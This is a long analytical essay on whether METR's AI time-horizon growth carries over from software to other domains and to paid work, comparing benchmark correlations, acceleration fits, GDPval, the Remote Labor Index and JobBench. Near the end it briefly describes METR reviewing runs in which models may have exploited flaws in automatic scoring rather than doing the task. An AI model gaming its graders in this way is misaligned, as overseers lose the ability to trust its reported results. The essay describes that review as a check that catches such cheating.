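AI can now complete much longer software tasks than it could at the time of the study. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information's coverage of METR's November update, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Forty hours is 24 times the 100 minutes of mid-2025. The comparison is loose, because METR has changed its tasks twice since then and the figure is second-hand.

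If computer use had kept pace with software, its horizon would now be between 24 minutes and an hour. This is a projection from the 2025 gap between the two, and new measurements could easily contradict it. One reason is that task difficulty may not rise steadily with length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that the difficulty of METR's software tasks hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Computer use was at the start of that range in 2025. If its tasks have a similar flat stretch, its horizon could have grown faster than software's for a while without the models improving any faster.

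METR's study included the robotics benchmark RLBench, but its summary of levels and growth rates leaves robotics out. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (November 2026), a survey, repeats METR's 2025 figure of a 40- to 100-fold gap for computer use. It attributes the success of software agents partly to conditions that software happens to satisfy, and warns that the domains it compares don't form a strict order of difficulty. That is a good reason not to take "two years behind" too literally, since a domain may need something that software never needed, and following software's path for two years then won't be enough. The survey also describes agents that produce 3D content by writing programs for modeling software and game engines, so programming skill carries over to some visual work.

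The cross-domain study does not fit a separate trend for cybersecurity, although METR's suite contains cyber tasks. METR pools these with its other tasks, so the suite's horizon could be too high or too low for cyber work. METR lists CVE-Bench, a test of dangerous cyber capabilities, among the benchmarks it would like to analyze.

*Think Fast* covers a wider mix of domains, including software, but measures only what models can do without writing out their reasoning before they answer (a chain of thought, or CoT). Under this restriction, horizons doubled every 373 days, compared with 182 days for METR's tasks, on which models can reason at length and use tools. Because the restriction on reasoning differs as well as the domains, the whole difference can't be attributed to the wider mix. The paper's separate estimates for each domain suggest that growth rates vary, but these estimates are noisy.

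Using data up to April 2026, *Think Fast* predicted that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. It cites a similar estimate of 30 minutes, for mathematics alone, from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Astra's exact horizon is uncertain because it comes close to saturating the tests, but even the bottom of the range is above the 2028 forecast. Slow past growth across a broad set of domains therefore doesn't guarantee slow growth in the future.

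In the table below, the growth rates in the first three rows are roughly comparable with each other, but the levels are comparable only to within a factor of several. The other rows measure different things, so averaging them with the first three would be misleading.

| Domain | Level (50% horizon) | Doubling time | Date | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, METR's own suite | about 100 minutes | about 4 months | mid-2025 | Good: people attempted most tasks |
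| Mathematics, science questions, competitive programming | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months | mid-2025 | Fair: detailed scores for several benchmarks, but many estimated lengths |
| Operating a computer | 40 to 100 times shorter than the rows above | similar, if the assumed steepness is right | March 2025 | Weak: total scores only for OSWorld |
| Tesla self-driving | rate only | about 20 months | mid-2025 | Weak: user reports, one company, separate method |
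| Questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | none | mid-2025 | Good evidence that length is the wrong measure |
| Software, METR's updated suite | about a working week | 3.6 months | November 2026 | Second-hand, and on different tasks |
| Mixed domains, without written reasoning | probably 15 to 40 minutes | 373 days before Astra | September 2026 | Fair for the rate; weak for the level, because the tests are nearly saturated |
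| Mathematics, without written reasoning | about 30 minutes | level only | September 2026 | Second-hand |

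## Test whether domains rise together

METR's cross-domain study has no growth rates for law, management or nursing, but a defender of narrow task suites could argue that those rates are unnecessary. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. If one general ability explains all the scores, a few convenient domains can represent the rest.

Epoch AI measured how closely benchmarks agree by calculating rank correlations, which compare the order in which two benchmarks place the same models. Epoch used 15 benchmarks, chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common, and sorted them into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (One paragraph of Epoch's data page gives these two figures in the opposite order, but the summary on that page and Epoch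 AI's newsletter agree on this one.)

The small difference supports the defence. A model's rank on one coding test predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test. But three of the four categories are technical, and the fourth combines everything else. Some pairs of benchmarks may also have very few models in common. With only five shared models, two unrelated benchmarks would correlate at 0.7 or more by chance about 12% of the time.

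### Why agreement does not settle the slope

Suppose a single general ability, g, does drive every domain, and each domain d responds to it with its own strength, k_d:

log2(horizon in d) = a_d + k_d × g

A model with a higher g is better at everything, so every pair of domains correlates perfectly. But the growth rate in each domain is proportional to k_d, and a single ability doesn't require k_d to be the same everywhere. If it is 1 for software and 0.2 for another domain, software horizons might double every 4 months while the other domain's double every 20:

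| Model | Release | Horizon in the fast domain | Horizon in the slow domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | month 0 | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| B | month 20 | 32 minutes | 2 minutes |
| C | month 40 | 17 hours | 4 minutes |

The models rank in the same order in both domains, so the rank correlation is 1.0. The ordinary correlation between the logarithms of the horizons is also 1.0, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of each variable. By month 40, the horizons in the two domains differ by a factor of 256.

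Scores on real benchmarks can also be closely correlated while rising at different speeds. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) finds an average correlation of 0.82 across eight benchmarks, but scores rise by 9 percentage points a year on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 34 on MATH, a mathematics test. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, and a nearly saturated test leaves little room for gains, so these rates don't show that mathematical ability grew nearly four times as fast as general knowledge.

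The single-ability argument therefore doesn't justify applying METR's doubling time to other work, though it could justify studying that work with fewer tests. If k_d stays constant, researchers could estimate it by testing a few models of different ages in a neglected domain, then use the software trend to predict how other models would perform there.

### Removing the effect of time

Benchmarks that cover a long period rank models similarly partly because newer models are better at almost everything. METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and Epoch points out that models so far apart will fall in a similar order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could differ more from those of other benchmarks.

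One remedy is to compare models released close together. Krakauer did this with four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.90 among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 among seven from the next six months, and 0.43 among four released after that. The decline could mean that the domains now rise together less, but four models are too few to show this, and correlations also fall when scores bunch near the top of a test.

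Another remedy is to fit a line to each benchmark's scores against release date, subtract it, and correlate the remainders, which show whether each model is better or worse than expected for its date. With 19 models and five benchmarks, Krakauer still finds an average correlation of 0.71. The first principal component, the single combined score that captures the most variation, accounts for 77% of the variation, down from 90% before the adjustment. Krakauer compares the 0.71 with the earlier average of 0.82, but that figure seems to come from the set of eight benchmarks. For these five, a first component of 90% implies an average correlation of about 0.87 before the adjustment, so removing the time trend had a somewhat larger effect than Krakauer's comparison suggests.

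In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) repeats the exercise with twelve benchmarks and 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Adjusting for release date lowers the main factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise. Zhu also cites an earlier analysis in which adjusting for model size, rather than date, lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

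Models that are unusually good for their date in one tested domain tend to be good in others, which supports the idea of a general ability. But this correlation doesn't show whether some domains improve faster than others, because subtracting each benchmark's trend removes the slopes we would need to compare.

To compare the slopes, researchers can regress the second domain's results on the first's, with both measured in doublings. In the example above, the coefficient is 0.2, the slow domain's speed divided by the fast one's. Researchers can then plot the residuals (the actual results minus the predicted ones) against release date. If the residuals turn downwards among recent models, the second domain has started to fall further behind than its past relationship with the first would predict.

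The residuals can't replace the coefficient, because in the example they are all zero even though one domain improves five times as fast as the other. If random error makes up 10% of the variation in the first domain's results, the coefficient will be about 10% too small, and the residuals will rise over time even when the true relationship never changes. The method also needs comparable horizons in both domains, which researchers don't have for most paid work.

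### Why the scores agree

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds.

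Only the deep world gives a reason to expect k_d to stay constant. In the contingent world, k_d depends on where companies invest, so progress in a domain could stall if companies stopped investing in it, even if that progress had correlated strongly with progress in software until then.

Epoch finds some weak evidence for the contingent world. In its data, the first component captures about half the variation in scores. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, is higher for models that are good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it, which fits the company's focus on agentic coding. Epoch thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, though training on that data could also improve other skills.

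The size of the general factor also depends on which tests go into the analysis. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. It takes this as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing, which is a different explanation from a general ability. The paper's data come from the same leaderboard as Zhu's, so the two results don't independently confirm each other. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one earlier study found three factors and another found one, and attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that don't cover all the relevant abilities.

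Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks are meant to resemble paid work: GDPval, the coding test Terminal-Bench, and two tests of conversational agents. They don't form a separate factor under the rule Zhu set in advance. But when Zhu predicts each one from the other benchmarks, three factors explain 80.8% of the variation, compared with 77.1% for a simple average. Three factors lose this advantage under another family of prediction methods, which fit worse overall. A single score therefore captures most of what these tests measure, but probably not all.

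Evidence from less technical domains is rare. *AGC-Bench* (2026), which tests creativity, finds that one factor accounts for 81.5% of the variation among 83 models across six creative domains. The factor remains after controlling for fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), so reasoning scores don't fully explain why models do well at creative work. But the factor may still partly reflect the models' release dates, and the result doesn't show how fast creativity improves.

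### Whether every measure sped up

If one ability drove progress in all domains in fixed proportions, a jump in the rate of progress would appear in every domain. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI looked for such a jump in four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It started with early data, then used progressively longer periods, and mainly compared how well the curves predicted the following six months.

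| Measure | Contents | Earliest fitting period ends | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | many benchmarks, extended back to March 2022 | June 2024 | yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon | the suite as revised in January 2026 | January 2024 | yes |
| Mathematics index | MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, a mock AIME and MathArena | September 2024 | yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | machine-learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools | January 2025 | no |

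The dates in the table don't mark when progress sped up. A pair of straight lines best fitted the three accelerating measures, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted any single measure about as well, so Epoch couldn't determine the growth rate precisely.

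A later analysis by Epoch AI, using data from September 2026, dates the first reasoning models to September 2024. Since then, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The two trend lines are almost 5 points apart in September 2024, which is about nine months of progress at the slower rate. When the index launched, 5 points was roughly equivalent to one doubling of METR's time horizon. On that conversion, the time horizon's doubling time fell from 10 months to a little over 4.

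The three accelerating measures aren't fully independent, because METR's horizon and FrontierMath are both inputs to the general index. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, although it is also a programming test. Epoch suggests that WeirdML's tight limits on attempts and tools make it unlike anything companies have recently trained for. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

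*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the evidence behind Lewis's suggestion that the 2024 acceleration may be an artefact. Many new benchmarks in 2024 tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Lewis finds that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. A similar change happens within METR's suite as models move from single steps to longer tasks. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 95% raises the success rate on the whole task from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement on individual steps could therefore look like acceleration. WeirdML is a single benchmark, so a changing mix of benchmarks wouldn't affect it.

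Lewis calls this analysis far from conclusive, since Epoch's method may have correctly accounted for the sharper benchmarks. The two explanations differ on whether the acceleration was real, but neither supports extending it to work outside mathematics and programming. For that work, METR's longer-run trend is a safer starting point than its post-2024 doubling time.

### Separate scores for separate domains

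Epoch AI has separate indices for mathematics and software. In these, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates only the models' capabilities. Each model needs scores on at least two benchmarks in the domain. Epoch also has a cybersecurity index, for which it adds 34 benchmarks because the general index has almost none on cybersecurity.

Keeping the slopes from the general fit ties each version to the general index's pace. Suppose general capability rises by 1 unit a year, while the log-odds of success rise by 4 a year on mathematics benchmarks and by 1 a year on the others. The general fit gives the mathematics benchmarks a slope four times as steep as the others. When Epoch uses that slope to calculate mathematical capability, the faster improvement again comes out as 1 unit a year.

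Claude models have mostly scored higher on the software version of the index than on the general one, and lower on the mathematics version, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). By Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the mathematics gap had shrunk to less than a point. A company's models can therefore gain on the general trend in one domain while their lead or lag in another changes.

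An independent 2026 extension of the index gives each model four scores instead of one and adds nine human reference groups, from average people to committees of experts. A single scale can't fit both people and models well, because most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate science questions very hard, while the reverse is true for many models.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models in late August 2026 |
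|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, WMDP | above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | about level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | unknown |

The human groups give each axis reference points that don't depend on the latest AI models, and the four scores predict held-out results much better than a single score does. But only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score. The statistical model's runs agreed on the axes only after it was given extra assumptions about how human groups and successive AI releases should rank. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently. The eight benchmarks that most clearly define the question-answering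 axis have no results for AI models released after mid-2024.

None of the four axes represents law, management or care work. Law and finance have one human comparison each, and both comparisons use the rate at which experts agreed with one another (79.6%), not the experts' scores on the tasks. Splitting the index into more axes doesn't provide evidence about work that its benchmarks barely test.

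### Work for which no benchmark exists

Correlations don't carry over reliably from one pair of domains to the next. Suppose coding correlates with reasoning at 0.68, Epoch's median across categories, and a future nursing benchmark turns out to correlate with reasoning at 0.68 too. The lowest possible correlation between nursing and coding is

0.68 × 0.68 − √((1 − 0.68²) × (1 − 0.68²)) = −0.08

Nursing could therefore be unrelated to coding even if both are fairly closely related to reasoning. Until the nursing benchmark exists, the correlation between nursing and reasoning is also unknown.

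The choice of models and benchmarks also favours finding that domains rise together. Epoch's comparison includes only benchmarks that share enough models with every other benchmark in the set, which excludes tests that few people have run. It also excludes single-purpose systems, such as a chess program or Tesla's driving software, and benchmarks on which every model scores zero. Those benchmarks are most likely to come from domains where progress is slow, so leaving them out makes progress look more uniform.

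Epoch suggests testing the single-ability explanation with a benchmark that measures something unusual and models haven't encountered in training. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what companies train on, and a task that seems unusual to a person may be familiar to a model. New benchmarks also tend to come from familiar fields. The mid-2026 additions listed in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) include tests of agentic work, cybersecurity, algorithm engineering, forecasting and research-level physics. For METR's trend, an unusual benchmark would be most useful if researchers ran both old and new models on it, because even with a high correlation, the doubling time for that work could be anywhere from 4 to 20 months.

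## Compare with tasks sampled from paid work

Some researchers have started to test neglected kinds of work by taking tasks from a list of occupations, or of jobs that clients have paid for, instead of collecting tasks that are convenient to score. If they sampled the list at random and tested every task they drew, each kind of work would, on average, make up the same share of the suite as it does of the list, and guesses about where AI will improve next could not bias the trend.

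No benchmark described here is that strict. The developers all began with a list and removed work they couldn't test, and then people or AI models chose or wrote the tasks. Even so, the results cover management and finance, for which METR's cross-domain study had no growth rates.

### GDPval

OpenAI used national statistics to choose the occupations in its GDPval benchmark. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total pay among those in which at least 60% of the work is digital. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

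Choosing occupations by pay prevents expectations about AI progress from affecting which ones are included, but the tasks were chosen less strictly. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on work they had done. They matched the tasks to O*NET's list of duties, but the tasks were not a random sample. A report or a price quotation is easier to turn into a test than a month of negotiation is. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

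To score a model, expert graders compare its work with that of a professional in their own occupation, without being told which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they judge the model's work to be at least as good. OpenAI did this for 220 of the 1,320 tasks, and each comparison took over an hour. Graders could sometimes guess the source from the style, and Grok's name occasionally appeared in its work. Graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, so a single comparison is unreliable, but each model's score averages nine comparisons per task.

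In OpenAI's first results, from autumn 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest of the seven models tested, at 47.6%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, gives the top score by February 2026 as 74%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 may be better. It clearly beat GPT-5.2 in a version of the test run by Artificial Analysis, but that version uses an AI judge to compare models with each other, so it doesn't score them against people.

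GDPval leaves out physical work, communication between people, and tasks that depend on proprietary software, personal data or extensive unwritten knowledge. Its prompts also supply the full context, and models do worse when they get less of it. A smaller problem affects the trend in scores. More than half of the tasks require online research, and Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% are set at a time that has now passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025. Models tested later can look up what happened, so scores may rise by a few points even if the models are no better.

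### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) started from transactions instead of occupations. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI took the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, removed those they couldn't test, and paid freelancers for samples of past work in the remaining 43. Each of the 240 projects, a few of which come from other sources, includes a brief, the input files, the professional's finished work and its price. The median price was $200 and the median time was 11.5 hours. The average time was 29 hours, about the same as in a random sample of Upwork jobs.

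Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that a majority accepts. In October 2025 an AI agent called Manus had the highest rate, 2.5%, or six projects. It earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, so its rate weighted by price was 1.2%.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two people who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are more reassuring. They rechecked every accepted project, and found no wrongly rejected work in a sample of 50.

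The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the newest rates: 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the results to July 2026. Import AI and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both give 16.1% for Fable 5 instead.

Better models account for only part of the rise. The first agents had an hour per project by default, whereas the latest have up to 24 hours. The latest also have more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticizes the work until it approves it or the money runs out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two, because it costs more to run. The rise therefore reflects progress in whole AI systems, including how much people are willing to spend on them.

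The Center also tried to replace its evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match people's 3.3% acceptance rate for projects from four earlier models. The judge then accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, whereas people had accepted 8.3%. The rise from the earlier models to Opus 4.8 would have been about three times as large, in percentage points, under the judge's scores as under people's.

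The index excludes physical work, teamwork, projects that require talking to the client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also excludes most legal work, because of privacy concerns, and desktop software, because evaluators had to be able to view everything in a web browser. Mazeika and colleagues dropped content writing because AI could already do many of the projects. That lowers measured capability, much as choosing questions that models fail does. They didn't remove individual projects from the other categories for this reason.

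### JobBench

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) selects tasks based on what workers want AI to do. The researchers used a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they would like an AI agent to take over each of their duties. The researchers kept 35 occupations with an average rating above 3 out of 5, giving priority to those with the highest total pay, and built 130 tasks around the duties that workers most wanted to hand over.

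How a benchmark selects tasks changes the kind of work it tests, even within one occupation. GDPval's reporter task is to edit an article using a prepared packet of sources. JobBench's requires comparing water-quality data across several years and checking it against official guidance before writing, because fact-checking is the work reporters most want to delegate.

An AI judge scores each answer against a list of requirements, about 36 per task. The requirements are grouped into chains, and a model gets credit for a chain only if it meets every requirement in it. On the harder half of the tasks, Opus 4.7 scored 45.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 42.7%. No model from outside Anthropic and OpenAI scored above 19%. A stronger AI judge gave nearly the same scores, but two AI judges can share the same faults, so this doesn't show that experts would agree.

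Li and colleagues kept only tasks for which different agents had together met more than 90% of the scoring criteria over repeated attempts. This removes badly written tasks, but also any task beyond current models. It therefore raises measured capability, and probably the measured rate of progress too, since the remaining tasks are ones that models are starting to manage. JobBench also leaves out physical duties and those whose results are hard to evaluate. Its one-hour limit per task rules out long-running work, and about half of the reference files in the harder set are synthetic.

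### Ratings by workers

Mertens and colleagues, at the research group MIT FutureTech, gave up realistic files and software to cover a much wider range of work. They had GPT-4 pick out the O*NET tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, which left 63% of the list. GPT-5 then wrote short, self-contained examples of these tasks. The researchers gave each example to five of 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

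People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. In more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of answers met this standard, and 27% were better than an average worker's. On tasks that take about an hour and a half, the share of the best models' answers that met the standard rose from about 60% in spring 2024 to just over 70% in summer 2025.

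Computing was not one of the models' strongest fields. They succeeded on 55.6% of computing and mathematical tasks, 56.0% of management tasks and 69.0% of tasks in installation, maintenance and repair. The last figure covers only the written part of those jobs, not the physical work.

The screening for time savings favors work that suits AI, which raises the measured level of capability. The examples also leave out work that involves opening files, using software or talking to people repeatedly. An example that fits in about 150 words, with an answer of at most 700 words, may contain little of what makes a day-long job difficult. Open Philanthropy and an unnamed technology company paid for the research.

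### Why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index disagree

GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 71% of comparisons on GDPval, but completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both figures can be right because the benchmarks test very different work.

Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, and usually produce text or office documents. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of design, video, audio and 3D modeling work. When it launched, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. The few successes included some audio and image work, report writing and collecting data from the web. The last two resemble GDPval's tasks.

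A difference in the mix of tasks can produce a gap of this size. Suppose a model completes 75% of writing jobs and 1% of multimedia jobs. It will score about 71% on a suite that is 95% writing and 5% multimedia, but about 2.5% on one that is 2% writing and 98% multimedia.

Brand and Burnham also point to the longer projects in the Remote Labor Index, but length probably explains less. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the index does not fall as projects get longer, and may even rise slightly. Longer tasks don't always mean lower scores across benchmarks, either. Tasks in APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and corporate legal work, take people only two hours on average, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30%, far below the best on GDPval. Its developers deliberately made the tasks harder for models and mixed the relevant files with irrelevant ones.

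The standards for success differ as well. GDPval's graders choose the better of two pieces of work, while evaluators for the Remote Labor Index reject a project as soon as they find a flaw that makes it unusable. A model can therefore win a GDPval comparison with work that still needs fixing.

### Comparing rates of progress

Percentage scores can't be set directly beside METR's doubling times, because they describe success on a fixed set of tasks, not growth in task length. Percentages are also compressed near 0 and 100, so a gain of five points means more at 2% than at 50%. Converting them to log-odds removes the compression:

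log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months. In log-odds, it rose from ln(0.025/0.975) = −3.66 to ln(0.158/0.842) = −1.67, a gain of 1.99, or 3.0 a year. GDPval's best score gained 1.14 in log-odds in about four months, or 3.4 a year. These two rates are similar, even though GDPval's score rose twice as many percentage points in half the time.

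| Test | Earlier best score | Later best score | Log-odds gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6% (autumn 2025) | 74% (February 2026) | 3.4 |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 4.2% (February 2026), 15.8% (July 2026) | 3.0 |
| JobBench, Claude Opus models | 21.9% (Opus 4) | 45.9% (Opus 4.7) | at least 1.1 |
| Worker-rated O*NET tasks | about 60% (spring 2024) | just over 70% (summer 2025) | 0.4 |
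| SWE-bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3% (eight months later) | 3.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% | 80.9% (six months later) | 0.7 |

The JobBench figure is a minimum because Opus 4 came out in May 2025, a year before the benchmark. The two coding benchmarks have the faults described earlier. SWE-bench Pro's rate would be closer to 2.8 without copied solutions, and faulty tests lower scores on SWE-bench Verified.

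The rates for paid work and for coding overlap almost completely, so the table gives no clear sign that progress on paid work is slower. But most of the rates are imprecise. The Remote Labor Index's rate would be 2.2 a year if Manus had completed ten projects instead of six, and 4.0 if it had completed three. Log-odds also rise faster on a test that separates strong models from weak ones more sharply, so equal rates on two tests don't prove equal progress.

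#### From log-odds to doubling times

To convert a log-odds rate into a doubling time, one also needs to know how much harder tasks become for models as they get longer:

doubling time in months = 12 × (fall in log-odds per doubling of task length) / (gain in log-odds per year)

On METR's suite, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.6. A four-month doubling time therefore means that the log-odds on a task of fixed length rise by 1.8 a year. On the worker-rated tasks, each doubling of length lowers the log-odds by only 0.093, and the log-odds at a fixed length rise by 0.411 a year, so the doubling time is 2.7 months.

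AI, then, is improving faster on the worker-rated tasks than on METR's when progress is measured by doubling time, but less than a quarter as fast when it is measured by success on a given task. In a year, a 50% chance of success would rise to 60% on a worker-rated task and to 86% on one of METR's. Mertens and colleagues prefer the success rate as a measure of progress because, when longer tasks are hardly any harder, even a tiny improvement gives a very short doubling time.

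Errors in the workers' estimates of task length could also make the doubling time too short, by making the effect of length look smaller than it is. If the true effect were twice as large as the measured one, the doubling time would be 5.4 months. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the workers' estimates would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference in steepness from METR's data, and they consider errors that large implausible.

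The doubling time for GDPval depends heavily on the assumed effect of task length. Its rate of 3.4 a year corresponds to a doubling time of about two months with METR's value for that effect, and about ten days with the value for worker-rated tasks. Converting the Remote Labor Index's rate to a doubling time is meaningless, because its longer projects aren't harder for models. But *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of long tasks in office software, finds that scores fall as human working time rises, especially sharply for AI agents.

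#### Comparing domains within one study

Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems, because the same researchers chose and scored all the tasks. On JobBench, Claude Opus models improved from 21.4% to 39.2% in computing and mathematics between Opus 4 and Opus 4.7, a gain of 0.86 in log-odds. Over the same period, they gained 1.11 across all occupations, 1.26 in management and 1.57 in administrative work. With only 65 tasks in the harder set, these differences may be due to chance, but they don't suggest that models are improving faster in computing than in other work. Mertens and colleagues also found that newer models improved by similar amounts in most groups of occupations.

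This is the best evidence so far that METR's slope is at most slightly too steep for self-contained work on a computer. It is weaker than it looks, because a computing question that a model can answer in 700 words is unlike the long programming jobs that companies train their models to do. It also doesn't cover the physical, confidential or collaborative work that the developers removed.

The level of METR's trend is a much poorer guide to paid work. METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6, so the model should complete about half of software tasks that take as long as the median project in the Remote Labor Index. But it completed only 4.2% of the index's projects. At 3.0 log-odds a year, the best models would need about a year to go from 4.2% to 50%, but that rate depends on a handful of early successes and on a testing setup that improved along with the models.

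## Check work that a program cannot score

Human judges for the Remote Labor Index reject work that a client couldn't use, while METR relies mainly on programs to decide whether a run has passed. This difference could explain part of the gap between METR's horizons and the low success rates on paid projects. A suite can be skewed even within a single domain, because two day-long software jobs can differ greatly in how easy it is to tell whether the result is good.

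Outside a benchmark, it can be hard to tell whether a task has succeeded. As Lee points out, workplace tasks often depend on other tasks, their goals may change partway through, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical scoring therefore biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks, even within computer science.

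### Messier tasks in METR's suite

METR examined this problem in its March 2025 paper. The critic Nathan Witkin, whose essay against the chart appeared in Transformer, quotes the five differences that METR listed between its tasks and real ones:

- A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the task can be.
- No task involves other agents to work with or compete against.
- Few tasks require a model to use a limited resource sparingly.
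- Very few tasks punish a single mistake.
- The environment usually stays the same unless the model changes it.

METR broke these differences down into 16 "messiness factors" and gave a messiness score to each task that takes people at least a minute. Models did worse on the messier half of these tasks than on the cleaner half, and according to Witkin, none succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. He thinks this should have been METR's headline result, because the messier tasks are closer to what software engineers do.

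The 30% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how long the tasks in each half are. On METR's usual success curve (β = 0.6), a model with a one-hour horizon passes about 77% of 15-minute tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. If the messier tasks were also longer, length could explain much of the difference between the halves, so a fair comparison would first match tasks by length.

After matching, the effect of messiness can be converted into a horizon. If messiness lowers the log-odds of success by m at every task length, then

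horizon on messy tasks = horizon on clean tasks × 2^(−m/0.6)

If a model passes 50% of clean tasks of a given length but only 30% of messy ones, its log-odds of success are 0.85 lower on the messy tasks. Its horizon on those tasks is about 2.7 times shorter, which is nearly six months of progress at four months per doubling. The difference in level would be real but fairly small compared with the gap METR found for computer use.

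This calculation probably understates the effect of real messiness, because even the messier half of the suite is quite clean. A program scores every task in the suite, and no task involves another agent, so comparing the halves can't show how much either feature matters.

The doubling time is the same on clean and messy tasks if m stays constant from one generation of models to the next, and longer on messy tasks if m grows. METR's suite is too small to detect a modest difference. Only about 104 of the original 170 tasks take people a minute or more, so splitting them into clean and messy halves leaves about 52 in each. A success rate of 30% on 52 independent tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, and METR's tasks are not fully independent. METR's Thomas Kwa says the data are insufficient for some analyses of subsets.

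### Code that passes its tests but that nobody would use

Even if a task is not messy, a program may pass work that a person would reject. METR reports that agents' performance "drops substantially" under holistic scoring, in which people judge whether the work is good enough as a whole.

METR adds human review to its automatic scoring. Language models, keyword searches and people look for runs in which a model may have exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score. This catches cheating, but a model can pass every test without cheating and still write code so bad that nobody would want to maintain it.

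Maintainers decide which changes go into a software project. They reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench's tests, according to a news summary, *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026). Their reasons include poor code quality and breaking the project's conventions. If that proportion held for a model that scored 80% on SWE-bench, maintainers would accept its code on only about 40% of the tasks.

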